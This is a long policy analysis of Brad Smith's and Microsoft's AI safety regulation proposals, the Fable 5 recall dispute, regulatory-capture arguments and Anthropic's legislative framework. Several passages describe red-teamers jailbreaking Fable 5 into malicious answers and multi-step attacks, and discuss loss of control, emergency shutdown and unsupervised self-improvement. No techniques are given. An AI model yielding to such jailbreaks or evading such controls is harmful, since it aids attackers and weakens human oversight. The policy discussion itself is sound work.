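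The safety brakes were for a different danger, that people might lose control of AI systems such as those running an electricity grid or a city's traffic lights. The government would list the kinds of system that needed brakes, and operators would have to build in a way for people to take back control and test it regularly. Smith compared the brakes with those on lifts, school buses and high-speed trains.

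These brakes would not have helped in June 2026, because they were for AI that was already running a power grid, and officials feared that somebody would use Fable 5 to attack one from outside. A licence would have been more relevant, but Congress never created the agency that would have issued it. Under a licensing system, Anthropic could not have sold Fable 5 until the agency approved it, and the agency could presumably have suspended the licence after Amazon's report.

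A month after the blueprint, Smith took the proposals to Brussels. In *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, Smith (2023) added that countries should accept one another's safety certificates for AI. He pointed to civil aviation, where common standards let an aircraft fly from Brussels to New York without being refitted.

### Self-regulation and Suleyman's caps

In February 2026 Smith sounded much less interested in legislation. According to Hersey's report at the time, he said AI companies did not need laws to do the right thing on child safety and the future of work. By December he was arguing that companies could not regulate themselves effectively while competing for customers, and that the industry "will not save itself", according to ABC News' *Microsoft president warns AI is 'slipping beyond our control'* (2026).

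The two positions are compatible if Smith meant in February only that companies shouldn't wait for a law before behaving well. A company can add protections for children today and still support a law that makes its rivals do the same. Smith was also concerned with different risks in December, mostly cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. He told Reuters that self-regulation "seldom sustains public trust" as a technology becomes more dangerous, which leaves room for self-regulation where the danger is smaller.

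But his December argument about competition applies to child safety at least as well as to hacking. A chatbot company that makes its product less absorbing for teenagers may lose them to one that doesn't. An employer that keeps staff on when AI could replace them may have higher costs than its competitors. If competition prevents companies from policing dangerous models, it probably also prevents them from policing these problems on their own. The February remark fits the July call for a light touch much better than the December plan.

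In September, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, was still calling on the companies themselves to act. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, reports him as saying that it was time for the leading developers to coordinate on safety, and that this would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models were. Disclosure would give outsiders some way to compare models from different companies, which is hard when each developer chooses its own tests, but it would not by itself stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model.

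Suleyman has also proposed technical caps, which are fixed limits that a developer may not exceed even if its model does well in a safety test. If the limit is on something countable, such as the computing power used in training, everyone can know it in advance and an inspector can check it fairly easily, so it would address Smith's July complaint better than a case-by-case review. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it, so someone would have to keep lowering the cap. A cap on an ability, such as how long a system may act without a person's approval, would track the danger more closely but would be harder to measure, and officials would need the kind of disclosure that Suleyman wanted from the companies.

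### October: milk, washing machines and emergency brakes

Smith gave a round of interviews in mid-October 2026 in which he complained that AI faced fewer safety rules than milk or washing machines. Digital Journal's *Microsoft's Brad Smith calls for 'real and effective' AI safety standards* (2026) quotes him as saying that governments and industry must "act with urgency". Mills (2026), in *AI Needs Safety Laws Like Washing Machines, Brad Smith*, lists three requests:

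- mandatory reports when AI causes harm;
- emergency brakes that can shut down rogue systems;
- independent, government-led evaluation of AI products before they reach the market.

In July, Smith had wanted assessment before release without specifying who would do it, but he now wanted the government to lead it. He had also changed his proposal for brakes, which in 2023 were meant for facilities such as power stations. Revell describes the October version as an emergency brake for AI developers.

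Developers of hosted models can switch them off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. In June, there was no rule on who could order this or on what grounds. Such a rule would not help with open-weight models people have already downloaded.

The two products in the household comparison support different parts of Smith's list. Milk regulation is quite close to what he wanted for AI. American dairies need permits, and inspectors can count the bacteria in a sample and compare the result with a published limit. Washing machines are regulated much more lightly. Manufacturers generally sell new models without seeking federal approval first, but they must promptly report a defect that could seriously hurt people, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall. The washing machine rules are a good precedent for incident reports and emergency brakes, but a poor one for evaluation before release.

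AI is harder to test than either product. Inspectors know which bacteria in milk make people ill and how to find them, but an AI model that passes a test can fail it days later because a researcher has found a new jailbreak. Smith's comparison is a fair argument that AI needs some rules, but it overstates how easily officials could copy them from the rules for other products.

### What the December plan would require

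Smith published the December plan, "AI safety can't wait", on Microsoft's blog and promoted it the same day on television and in a speech in Washington. He could point to a month of cyberattacks and outages, some linked to AI agents, that had disrupted government agencies, banks, travel companies and telecommunications firms, according to ABC News. OpenAI and Anthropic had also just confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. 송 (2026) writes in *마이크로소프트 사장 “AI가 통제 벗어나”…2027년 상반기 내 출시 중단 법안 통과 촉구* that Smith thought recent safety measures by the American, British and French governments did not go far or fast enough.

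The plan has five parts. The last column of the table lists the questions that Congress would have to answer before anyone could apply each part. For the final row, other governments would have to answer them.

| Proposal | Who must act, and when | Who would enforce it | What a law would have to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government evaluation | Developers, before they release a model at the "true frontier" | A federal agency with power to delay or halt the release | Which models qualify, what counts as too dangerous, and how long a review may take |
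| Customer checks | Cloud companies, when a customer wants large amounts of computing or high-risk AI abilities | The federal government | How much computing is large, and what behaviour is suspicious |
| Limits on the most dangerous uses | Anyone using AI to break codes or letting it improve itself unsupervised | The federal government | What counts as a code-breaking system, and how much supervision is enough |
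| Incident preparedness | Companies, after certain serious incidents | Government, working with industry on the response | Which incidents count, who reports them and how quickly |
| International recognition | Governments, when another country has approved a model | Each country's own regulator | Whose tests are good enough, and what happens if an approval lapses |

Smith meant government tests to supplement a developer's own safeguards, independent evaluation and oversight by the developer's board, according to a report citing the Turkish newspaper *Yeni Şafak*.

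### Government evaluation and the FDA comparison

Under the plan, the government could stop or delay the release of a model it thought too dangerous, or demand further safety improvements first. Smith wanted Congress to give an executive agency the authority to impose safety standards, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) vets and approves drugs, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026), a Reuters story. He also wanted the government to hire more AI safety experts to run the tests.

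The Reuters story calls this consistent with his 2023 proposal for licences. That is broadly right, but a licence and a power to halt can work differently. A licence makes the developer wait for officials to approve a model, while a power to halt lets the developer release it unless officials object. If the agency is short of staff and does nothing, the model stays off the market under a licence but can be released under a power to halt.

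Drug law contains both arrangements, so the comparison does not show which one Smith wants. A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA has approved it. But it can usually begin testing a drug on people 30 days after applying to do so, unless the FDA objects. The 30-day version looks much more practical for AI, because the FDA takes about a year to review an ordinary application to sell a new drug, and by then a frontier model may be well behind its competitors.

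The FDA also sets a demanding standard for transparency, which supports Smith's original complaint. It publishes guidance on the evidence it wants, and a company whose application fails gets written reasons and can ask for a hearing. An agency could have FDA-like powers without doing any of this. For example, if Congress made the NSA's classified test compulsory, Smith would have complete rules that were not transparent.

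Officials could judge whether a model is "too dangerous" by what it can do, or by what it adds to the models people already have. The choice would have mattered for Fable 5, because Anthropic's defence, that weaker models could find the same flaws, is nearly irrelevant under the first test but decisive under the second.

There is a good case for either comparison. If ten models on sale can already help a burglar, withholding an eleventh does little to protect householders. But if officials always compare a new model with the last one, each small increase in risk may look acceptable even as the models become far more dangerous overall. A statute could specify which comparison the agency should make. Otherwise, developers would argue over it with every release.

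### Which models are at the "true frontier"?

Smith would require evaluation only for models at the "true frontier", so Congress would need to set a legal threshold for that phrase. The word "true" suggests a narrow group, perhaps a few new models a year from a handful of developers, rather than every model companies advertise as frontier AI.

Lawmakers elsewhere have set thresholds based on the amount of computing used to train a model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses a systemic risk. Developers can estimate how much computing a model will need before training begins, but both thresholds could miss a small model built specially for hacking.

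A threshold based on ability would cover a small model that is good at hacking, but only after somebody had tested it. The agency would therefore have to examine some models just to find out whether they met the threshold for examination. A quick screening test could keep this manageable.

Congress could also define the frontier relatively, as the models that match or beat the best already on sale. This is closest to the ordinary meaning of the word, and it keeps the number of reviews small. But suppose officials require a review of any model within 5% of the best score on a hacking test, and the best score rises from 60 to 90 in a year. A new model scoring 60 would need a review in January but not in December, although it would be no less useful to a criminal. That might be acceptable if defences improved just as fast, but Smith's own evidence suggests that they haven't. He wrote that some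 organisations could no longer keep up with software patches.

A fixed threshold has the opposite problem, because more models cross it as the technology improves, including cheap ones that nobody would call advanced. An agency that began with five reviews a year might soon face hundreds. Congress would probably have to let the agency adjust the threshold, and the useful safeguard would be to require it to publish each change before the change took effect.

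### Customer checks by cloud companies

Microsoft proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of customers who ask for large amounts of computing or high-risk AI abilities, and watch for signs of misuse. It compared this with the know-your-customer duties that governments placed on banks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to *The Guardian*, as relayed by 송. Those rules require banks to identify their clients and report suspicious transactions.

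The News International describes a slightly different target, customers who develop AI on rented computers, and presents the checks as part of the effort to limit China's access to advanced AI. American export controls restrict sales of the best chips to China, but a Chinese company may be able to rent the same chips from an American cloud company. The checks would make it harder for the Chinese company to conceal its identity by using an intermediary, provided that the cloud company checked who owned the customer as well as the name on the account.

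The idea predates the plan. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report some of the large AI models those customers trained. Smith's version would also cover people who want to use a dangerous ability in a finished model.

Smith argued that the checks would add a layer of protection against open-weight models. This is one of the more useful parts of the plan, because governments have few other ways to control a model that anyone can download. Running a large open-weight model at scale takes expensive computers, which many users rent. The checks would not cover anyone who owned enough hardware, rented it from a foreign company outside the rules, or ran a small model on a laptop.

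Money is a natural unit for banks' thresholds. Cloud companies would need something similar, and customers could get around it. If checks began at 1,000 chips for a month, a customer that wanted 1,500 could avoid them by renting 500 from each of three companies. Splitting cash transactions to avoid a report is itself an offence under banking law, and banks watch for it. A cloud company cannot see what a customer is doing on another company's cloud, so the government would have to collect reports and match them.

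Watching for misuse is harder than checking a customer's identity. A security company testing its client's defences may send a model much the same requests as a criminal preparing an attack. If cloud companies reported both, officials would soon have more reports than they could read. To tell the two apart, the companies would have to inspect their customers' work closely, and hospitals and law firms would reasonably ask who was reading their data. An identity check at sign-up is much less intrusive, and Congress could start there.

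### Limits on code-breaking and self-improvement

Smith also wanted legal limits on developing and using AI's most dangerous abilities. His main example was AI designed to break encryption, the mathematical scrambling that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. He wanted the government to consider restricting private use of such AI. 송 reports that Smith went further on CNBC, saying developers should hold back any model able to break encryption because bank accounts, water systems and power grids would be the first things at risk.

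A law restricting AI systems "designed to" break codes would cover very different systems from one restricting those "able to" do so. OpenAI and Anthropic found the weaknesses they reported while testing new models. A restriction on purpose-built code-breaking tools might not have applied to either company. A restriction based on ability would have applied, but a developer can discover that ability only by looking for it. A badly written law could therefore punish a company that tested its model carefully and spare one that never checked.

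Cryptographers also have reason to be wary, because they learn whether a code is safe by trying to break it, and much of that work happens in universities and private companies. If the law barred them from using the best tools, hostile governments might find the next flaw first. It would help to exempt approved researchers and require them to report what they find to the government first, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their discoveries.

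The danger may also be partly temporary. Days before the plan appeared, Microsoft joined other technology companies in urging organisations to quickly adopt a more advanced form of encryption, BNN Bloomberg reports. Once they do, a model that can break only the older codes will matter less, though messages already copied would remain exposed.

The proposed limit on unsupervised self-improvement concerns AI that designs or trains better AI without a person in control. Evaluation before release would come too late for this risk, because the improvement would happen inside a developer's data centre, possibly months before the company had a product to sell. An inspector would need to see how the developer worked, including which decisions it had left to machines.

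The word "unsupervised" is hard to enforce because supervision can mean very different things. A researcher who approves every change an AI system proposes to its successor could claim to supervise it, but so could one who reads a summary on Friday of the 4,000 changes it has made since Monday. A law could instead require human approval at specific points, such as the start of a large training run or a change to the safeguards. This would be easier to check than a general duty to supervise, though approval means little if the person giving it does not understand what the system has done.

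ABC News reported that Smith had raised the possibility of moving some of the riskiest AI research to government laboratories. *The Guardian*, as relayed by 송, described a much more drastic idea of confining the most advanced AI research to governments and national laboratories, as with nuclear research. In either version, someone would need to identify dangerous research before it began, and a government laboratory would need far more computing power than an ordinary university has.

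### Incident reports and foreign approvals

Under the plan, companies would have to report certain serious AI incidents, and government and industry would prepare a joint response. Smith's account of the autumn's outages explains why he paired the two. Organisations under pressure to install security patches quickly spent less time testing them, and some of the patches caused new failures. If a shared warning identified the urgent patches, a hospital could install, say, two that week and test the other thirty properly.

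The value of the reports depends on how soon they are due and which events must be reported. A rule that covered only incidents that caused harm would be simple to apply, but it would leave out near misses, which aviation regulators collect because they reveal a fault before anyone dies. An AI near miss might be a jailbreak that nobody has yet used for a crime. Developers would report near misses more readily if officials kept the reports confidential at first, but outsiders would then struggle to tell whether the government had acted on them.

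The idea of international recognition goes back to Smith's 2023 argument about aviation. If Britain accepted an American approval, a developer would not have to repeat the whole review there. Smith also wanted countries to cooperate on customer checks, which makes sense because a customer refused by an American cloud company could otherwise go to a foreign one.

Recognition works in aviation because regulators largely know how their counterparts test an aircraft. American officials have classified their main test of AI models, so a British regulator would have to accept the result with little knowledge of how the test works. Recognition could also encourage developers to seek approval wherever the review was easiest. A common minimum test would reduce both problems, but governments would still have to agree on what happens when one withdraws an approval and the others think the model is safe.

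### Fable 5 under the December plan

If Congress had passed the plan in 2025 and CAISI's testers had been working for the new agency in June 2026, Anthropic would have known well before 9 June that Fable 5 needed an evaluation. The model shared its underlying system with Mythos 5, so almost any definition of the true frontier would have included it. The agency would also have recorded whether it approved the launch.

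Whether Fable 5 would have passed is much less certain. Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak by 11 June, two days after the launch, so government testers with several weeks might have found it too. They would then have had to judge how much it mattered. If the law counted only what a model added to existing ones, Anthropic would have had a good argument for release. Otherwise, the agency might have demanded a better filter. Anthropic built one within the 18 days of the June dispute, so that demand might have delayed the launch by two or three weeks. The delay would have annoyed Foundry customers, but none would have lost a service they were already using.

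According to Anthropic, CAISI later called even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, so the testers might equally have missed the jailbreak or thought it harmless. Fable 5 would then have gone on sale with the government's approval, and Jassy would still have had something to tell the Treasury on 11 June.

The outcome then depends on whether the power to halt a release continues after the release. Smith described a power to delay a launch or demand improvements, which applies to a model the public does not yet have. The News International reports a broader authority to pause deployments, which could include a model already in use. If the power ended at launch, Lutnick would have been back where he was on 12 June, able to make a request that Anthropic could decline and to send an export-control letter if it did. The plan would have left the same gap that Smith complained about in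 July.

If the power covered models already on sale, officials could have ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone without relying on export law. The agency would still have had to decide that evening whether Amazon's report was serious enough, and the plan leaves that judgement to officials.

An incident rule might have given them better evidence than a chief executive's phone calls, and Anthropic would have known from a written report what it had to answer. But a rule limited to cases where AI had caused harm would not have applied, because nobody had reported an attack using the jailbreak. It is also unclear whether Amazon, which found the fault, or Anthropic, which made the model, would have had to file the report.

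Customer checks could have made the suspension narrower. Microsoft and other cloud companies would already have verified some of the organisations using Fable 5 for sensitive work, and officials could have let those customers continue while everyone else waited. But the same records would have made it easier to cut off only foreign customers.

The limits on code-breaking and self-improvement would have been irrelevant because Amazon's report concerned flaws in software. Anthropic could have complied with both limits and still received the same order.

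Anthropic would also have wanted to know how to get the model's suspension lifted. Smith's plan would let officials demand safety improvements before a launch, and a law could apply the same approach to a suspension by requiring officials to list the faults to fix. Without a deadline for reviewing the fixes, the company could still have spent 18 days or much longer negotiating.

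## Whether Microsoft's proposals favour Microsoft

A company that asks for regulation of its own industry may expect to gain from it. After Smith complained in October that milk faced more safety rules than AI, The Business Index's *Why Microsoft Wants AI Regulated Like a Carton of Milk* (2026) asked whether Microsoft was being noble or "quietly building a moat", a barrier to competitors. George Stigler had argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it mostly benefits them, a problem now known as regulatory capture.

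Against Microsoft, the argument goes like this:

1. A safety law creates fixed costs, such as lawyers, testing staff and secure computers, which a company pays whatever its size.
2. A large company carries those costs more easily, because it spreads them over more revenue.
3. Microsoft is very large.
4. So a safety law would protect Microsoft from its rivals.

The invented companies below illustrate the first two steps. Suppose that complying with a law costs every developer $20 million a year.

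| Illustrative company | Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small developer | $200 million | 10% |
| Medium-sized developer | $10 billion | 0.2% |
| Very large company | $200 billion | 0.01% |

A small developer with a 10% profit margin would lose its entire profit, while the very large company would barely be affected. Delay could hurt the small developer even more. If a month-long review costs each company $30 million in sales, the small developer loses 15% of its yearly revenue and the very large company loses 0.015%.

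The conclusion also requires Microsoft's rivals to be much smaller and subject to the same rules. Google and Amazon are not much smaller. OpenAI is, but Microsoft alone received $24.1 billion from it last year, and $20 million is less than 0.1% of that. A fixed cost seriously threatens only small developers and newcomers, so the conclusion depends largely on whether the law covers them.

### What happened after Europe's data-protection law

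The European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 25 May 2018. The law limits how companies collect and share personal data, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied how the law affected the technology vendors that websites use to place adverts, host videos or count visitors. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, through a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site used.

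A week after enforcement began, websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Both changes had disappeared from the market as a whole by the end of the year, but they lasted longer in advertising, which regulators scrutinised most. Concentration there rose by 25.3% at first and was still 6.3% above its old level in December.

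The websites caused this shift by choosing which vendors to drop. A website can get into legal trouble by sharing data with a careless vendor, so a well-known vendor may look safer. Large vendors can therefore gain from a law even if their small competitors can easily afford to comply. Johnson and colleagues did not observe vendors' prices. They also had no clean group of unaffected websites for comparison, so their figures for the first week are more reliable than those for December.

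Research on phone apps offers more evidence about small producers. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using an economic model of the market, they estimate that in the long run the law cuts consumer surplus (the value users get beyond what they pay) by about a third, not counting the value of better privacy.

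Some of the vanished apps were surely worthless, but *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the number of new apps that went on to succeed also fell by more than 40%. The law made apps less intrusive but more time-consuming to develop.

### How far this evidence applies to AI

The app research is a poor guide to competition between frontier developers. Almost anyone can make a phone app, so a modest legal cost can decide whether making one is worthwhile. A company that has spent a billion dollars training a model is unlikely to abandon it over $20 million in compliance costs. The GDPR also covers two-person app studios as well as Google, whereas Smith wants evaluation only at the "true frontier".

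The research is more useful for predicting what would happen if the threshold covered ordinary developers. A fixed threshold would gradually come to cover them, so a law could start out harmless to small firms and ten years later protect large firms from competition, without anybody amending it.

The websites' behaviour probably carries over better. A bank's lawyers, faced with a new AI law, may prefer to buy from Microsoft or Google because nobody will blame them for it. But government approval could weaken this habit. Websites had to guess which vendors complied with the GDPR, but a bank could check whether an agency had approved a small developer's model. Approval might even help an unknown company more than it helps OpenAI, which already has a reputation.

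Enforcement would differ too. European regulators fined no one in the web-vendor industry until the end of 2020, which may be one reason the changes faded so quickly. An agency that can stop a product from going on sale is harder to ignore, so any advantage for large companies might last longer.

### Review at the frontier

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would bear much of the burden of compulsory evaluation, because they build many of the most capable models. Microsoft's own MAI models mostly do common tasks cheaply, and many would probably fall below the threshold. Each review would give Microsoft's developers a few more weeks to catch up with its suppliers. The proposed limit on unsupervised self-improvement could have a similar effect, since it would most restrict the developers that have gone furthest in using AI to build AI.

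Microsoft would benefit as a follower while the leaders waited, whereas in the standard argument a leader benefits by keeping newcomers out. But the delay would cost Microsoft money through its OpenAI shares and its cut of OpenAI's revenue. Amazon is in much the same position because it is a large investor in Anthropic and also sells OpenAI's models. Google has less to gain from slowing the leaders because it is one of them, though it can easily afford the reviews.

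A review with no firm deadline would most clearly hurt a company trying to reach the frontier for the first time. OpenAI can sell older models while officials examine a new one, but a newcomer may have nothing else to sell, and its investors may not know whether the review will take three weeks or six months. A firm deadline would help that company much more than it would help Microsoft.

### Open-weight models below the frontier

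Smith's plan would not require evaluations for open-weight models below the frontier. This would benefit Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, businesses that want to run a model themselves, and smaller cloud companies that rent computers to those businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic would face more competition for their cheaper models, and so would Microsoft's MAI division.

This is good evidence against the moat theory. A company trying to use the law to eliminate cheap competitors would be unlikely to leave them such a large exemption. But Microsoft has a commercial reason to support the exemption. As The News International points out, open-weight models give cloud providers more business by spreading demand for computing beyond a few big AI developers. Microsoft can rent out the computers that run a model even if the model is free.

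The same law could be hard on developers of frontier open-weight models. Officials can't recall a model once it has been downloaded, so they would have good reason to set a higher standard for it. They could stop an American developer from publishing such a model, but they couldn't make a Chinese developer submit one. Their main power over the Chinese model would be to forbid American clouds from hosting it. If they did, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would gain American customers, while American open-weight developers would face the strictest rules.

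### Customer checks

The customer checks would apply to "major" US cloud providers, according to The News International. Microsoft, Amazon and Google would therefore bear the immediate cost and lose some sales to Chinese companies. Smaller American cloud providers would avoid the cost and might attract customers who dislike being monitored.

The exemption might not last. If criminals moved to the smaller clouds, Congress would be under pressure to extend the checks to those clouds, and the fixed-cost argument would then fully apply. A small cloud would need software to verify identities, people to investigate alerts and lawyers to decide what to report. Microsoft could spread the cost of the same work over thousands of large customers. The cost to a small cloud would be limited, however, because the plan focuses on customers who want large amounts of computing, and a small cloud may have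 few of them.

Microsoft also has a conflict of interest that doesn't come from its size. A start-up might train a model on Azure to compete with Microsoft's MAI models. If the law required Microsoft to look for suspicious behaviour, Microsoft could learn a lot about the start-up's work. Amazon and Google would have the same opportunity with their own customers. A law could forbid monitoring staff from sharing what they see with the staff who build models, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether they complied.

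### International recognition

If countries recognised one another's approvals, any American company that sells widely abroad would benefit, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Chinese developers would be at a disadvantage if the United States and its allies recognised only one another's approvals. A European developer such as Mistral could gain or lose, because it could sell more easily in America but its American competitors could also sell more easily in France.

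A small exporter would benefit most from recognition in proportion to its revenue. Suppose the $20 million in the earlier example pays for separate $4 million reviews in five countries. If all five countries fully recognised a single review, the small developer's cost would fall from 10% of revenue to 2%, while the largest company's would fall only from 0.01% to 0.002%. This part of the plan would reduce the advantage of size, provided small developers could use it on the same terms.

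### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft can answer the charge by pointing out that its threshold spares small firms and that the heaviest duties fall on companies like itself. Microsoft's internal *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) similarly aims to identify highly capable models early "without imposing requirements on less capable models", which the company's more general AI rules cover.

The reply is right about the smallest firms but less convincing about Microsoft's own burden, because the company has already put in place some of what it wants the law to require. In 2023 Microsoft wrote that it and OpenAI had together defined capability levels that trigger a review before a model's first release, and that they had a joint safety board for these reviews, according to *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. A new law would therefore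 cost Microsoft and OpenAI less than it would cost a newcomer starting from nothing.

Microsoft also helps develop the tests. UC Today's *The New Standard* reports that the company contributes to two industry groups, the Frontier Model Forum and MLCommons, that are working to standardise safety benchmarks. This work needs people with technical knowledge, but a company that helps write a test learns early how to pass it. An agency that adopted industry tests could limit this advantage by publishing drafts and inviting smaller developers to comment.

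The consistency of Smith's requests is better evidence of sincerity. He asked for licences in May 2023, and AGORA records that Microsoft supported a coordinated global licensing regime for frontier models that October. Microsoft then had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, so licensing would have slowed its most important partner. Microsoft's business had changed a lot by December 2026, when it sold several developers' models and was building more of its own, yet Smith was still asking for compulsory review. However, Microsoft was a very large company throughout, so its advantage of size had not changed.

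### Microsoft's record on actual laws

Microsoft's lobbying has been less consistent than Smith's speeches. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that Microsoft and Google had lobbied EU officials to lighten the AI Act's burden on large AI providers. The two companies argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes, rather than on those that build general-purpose models. A month before that report, Smith had proposed licences for the most powerful of those models.

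In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists acting for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were urging the Senate to ban states from regulating AI for ten years, though Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly criticised the ban. The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. The ban would have blocked state laws without creating the single national law that a company could reasonably prefer to fifty state ones.

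Lobbying is a fixed cost that favours large companies. Microsoft spent roughly $10 million on federal lobbying in each of 2023 and 2024. A developer with $200 million in revenue could not justify anything close to that, so legislators are likely to hear much more about how a draft bill would affect Microsoft than about how it would affect smaller developers.

Facial recognition is the closest precedent for Smith's current campaign. He called for laws on it in July 2018 and later warned that without them, competition would push companies into a race to the bottom. In 2020 Washington, Microsoft's home state, passed a law on government use of the technology with Microsoft's support. The bill's sponsor, state senator Joe Nguyen, was also a Microsoft employee. The law generally requires agencies to get a warrant for continuous surveillance and requires vendors to let outsiders test their systems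 for accuracy and bias.

The American Civil Liberties Union had wanted a moratorium instead, which would have closed a market that Washington's law kept open. The law also imposed a testing duty that a cloud company could meet fairly easily. But Microsoft also gave up sales when it said in June 2020 that it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until a national law was in place. Amazon and IBM announced their own limits the same week, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

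In that case Smith wanted a real law that Microsoft could accept, and the same is probably true of AI. His general support for regulation is therefore a weak guide to which bill Microsoft will back once Congress has to choose a threshold, a deadline and a penalty.

### Motive and merit

A proposal can be good for both Microsoft and everyone else. The economist Bruce Yandle made a similar point in 1983 using American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited from them. The bootleggers' profits don't show whether the laws were right or wrong.

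Microsoft's motive still matters when the company is the main source for a claim, such as how cheaply a small cloud provider could monitor its customers. Congress should check such claims with small cloud providers. Motive also matters in the details of a rule, because a company can gain a lot from a clause that adds nothing to safety. Compulsory evaluation of dangerous models would be reasonable even if Microsoft had never suggested it, but charging every developer the same price for it would be harder to defend.

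The FDA, which Smith cites as a model, has partly solved that problem. In 2025 it charged about $4.3 million to review a typical new drug application, but it can waive the fee for a small company's first application. If taxpayers funded the extra AI testers that Smith wants the government to hire, a small developer would pay less.

Under the current system, Microsoft's private briefing on the voluntary review framework gives it an advantage over every developer that did not attend. Smith's original request for transparent rules would remove that advantage, which makes it the hardest of his requests to explain as an attempt to keep competitors out.

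## What other AI companies said

No other AI company appears to have answered Smith's July remarks directly. Nolan's interview included no reply from another company, and Benioff had made similar comments a few hours earlier. But Anthropic and OpenAI had both published plans for a federal law in early June, before Commerce acted against Fable 5. Both plans would require testing of the most capable models, but only Anthropic's would let the government stop a release.

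### Anthropic's argument against the recall

In its 12 June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the order against Fable 5 did not meet those principles. Smith made a similar complaint about the method four weeks later but, unlike Anthropic, thought officials were right to act.

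Anthropic mainly argued that the standard applied to Fable 5 would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by every frontier developer. Officials had recalled the model after hearing of one narrow jailbreak, and Anthropic said all safeguards now in use have some. Probably no developer can yet prevent them all.

Anthropic had planned for jailbreaks. It tried to ensure that any jailbreak would either be narrow or take a lot of resources to find, and it kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could study attacks. Under this approach, a jailbreak's seriousness depends on how much it helps an attacker. Anthropic said the jailbreak in Amazon's report enabled little that OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 could not already do.

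One objection is that officials may have meant a narrower standard. A narrow jailbreak may matter more in a model with Mythos 5's hacking ability than in a weaker one, and a rule that blocked the release only of models with that ability would not affect most of the industry. Anthropic assumed the broadest version, though Lutnick was partly to blame because he never stated a standard.

British tests also made Fable 5 look less secure than Anthropic's statement suggested. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes Xander Davies, who leads the team at Britain's AI Security Institute that attacks models to find their weaknesses. He wrote on 9 June that the team had got malicious answers from Fable 5 within a few hours. After two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. Davies called this "substantial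 progress" towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic could still truthfully say that nobody had found one, but an official who had read Davies's post would have had more reason to take Amazon's report seriously.

A halt to new models also does not prove that a standard is wrong. If developers cannot secure models that can attack a power grid, perhaps they should stop releasing them for a while. Anthropic therefore also needed to show that Fable 5 was about as safe as the models already on sale. Anthropic said it was, but the British results cast some doubt on that claim.

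Forecast International points out that two days before the order, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a model if a third-party assessment found unacceptable risks in one of four areas, including cybersecurity. Officials could say they did this, with Amazon as the third party, although Anthropic's proposal, which bars evaluators with a financial interest in the developer, would disqualify Amazon.

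### The law Anthropic wants

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they can carry passengers. He wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of a model that fails. His four areas of risk were hacking, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

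The detailed proposal published with the essay, the Advanced AI Framework by Anthropic (2026), is more cautious. It would apply only to developers that meet two conditions:

- They build models that take more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train.
- They earn more than $500 million a year from AI, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

These developers would have to test their models for the four risks and publish a risk report at least every six months. They would also have to regularly hire an independent evaluator to publish a review of their report. Anthropic admits that there are not yet enough mature evaluators for this, and suggests that a government agency could eventually do the work alongside or instead of them. Anthropic already submits its models to CAISI and the British institute before release.

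The framework lists ways for Congress to "block or deter" dangerous models. An agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release more models until it had corrected a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. To limit abuse, Congress could require the agency to go to court for these remedies, and could also forbid it to act on its own assessment of a risk. Unlike an aircraft maker, a developer would not clearly need approval before each launch.

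Those limits would have made it hard for officials to act on 12 June. They would have needed one of four violations, such as a missing risk report or a finding of serious danger by Anthropic or its evaluator. A warning from Amazon's chief executive would not have counted. In an emergency, the agency might be able to impose a temporary restriction, but it would still need a violation, and the restriction would lapse unless a court upheld it. An evaluator would have had to check Amazon's report very quickly.

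This would protect developers from the kind of order Anthropic received, but it might also leave a dangerous model on sale for days. Microsoft's December plan has the opposite weakness, since it gives an agency the power to halt a release but leaves Congress to write the safeguards. Anthropic says its options can be "mixed and matched", so Congress could, for example, let the agency act alone for a week and require a court's approval after that.

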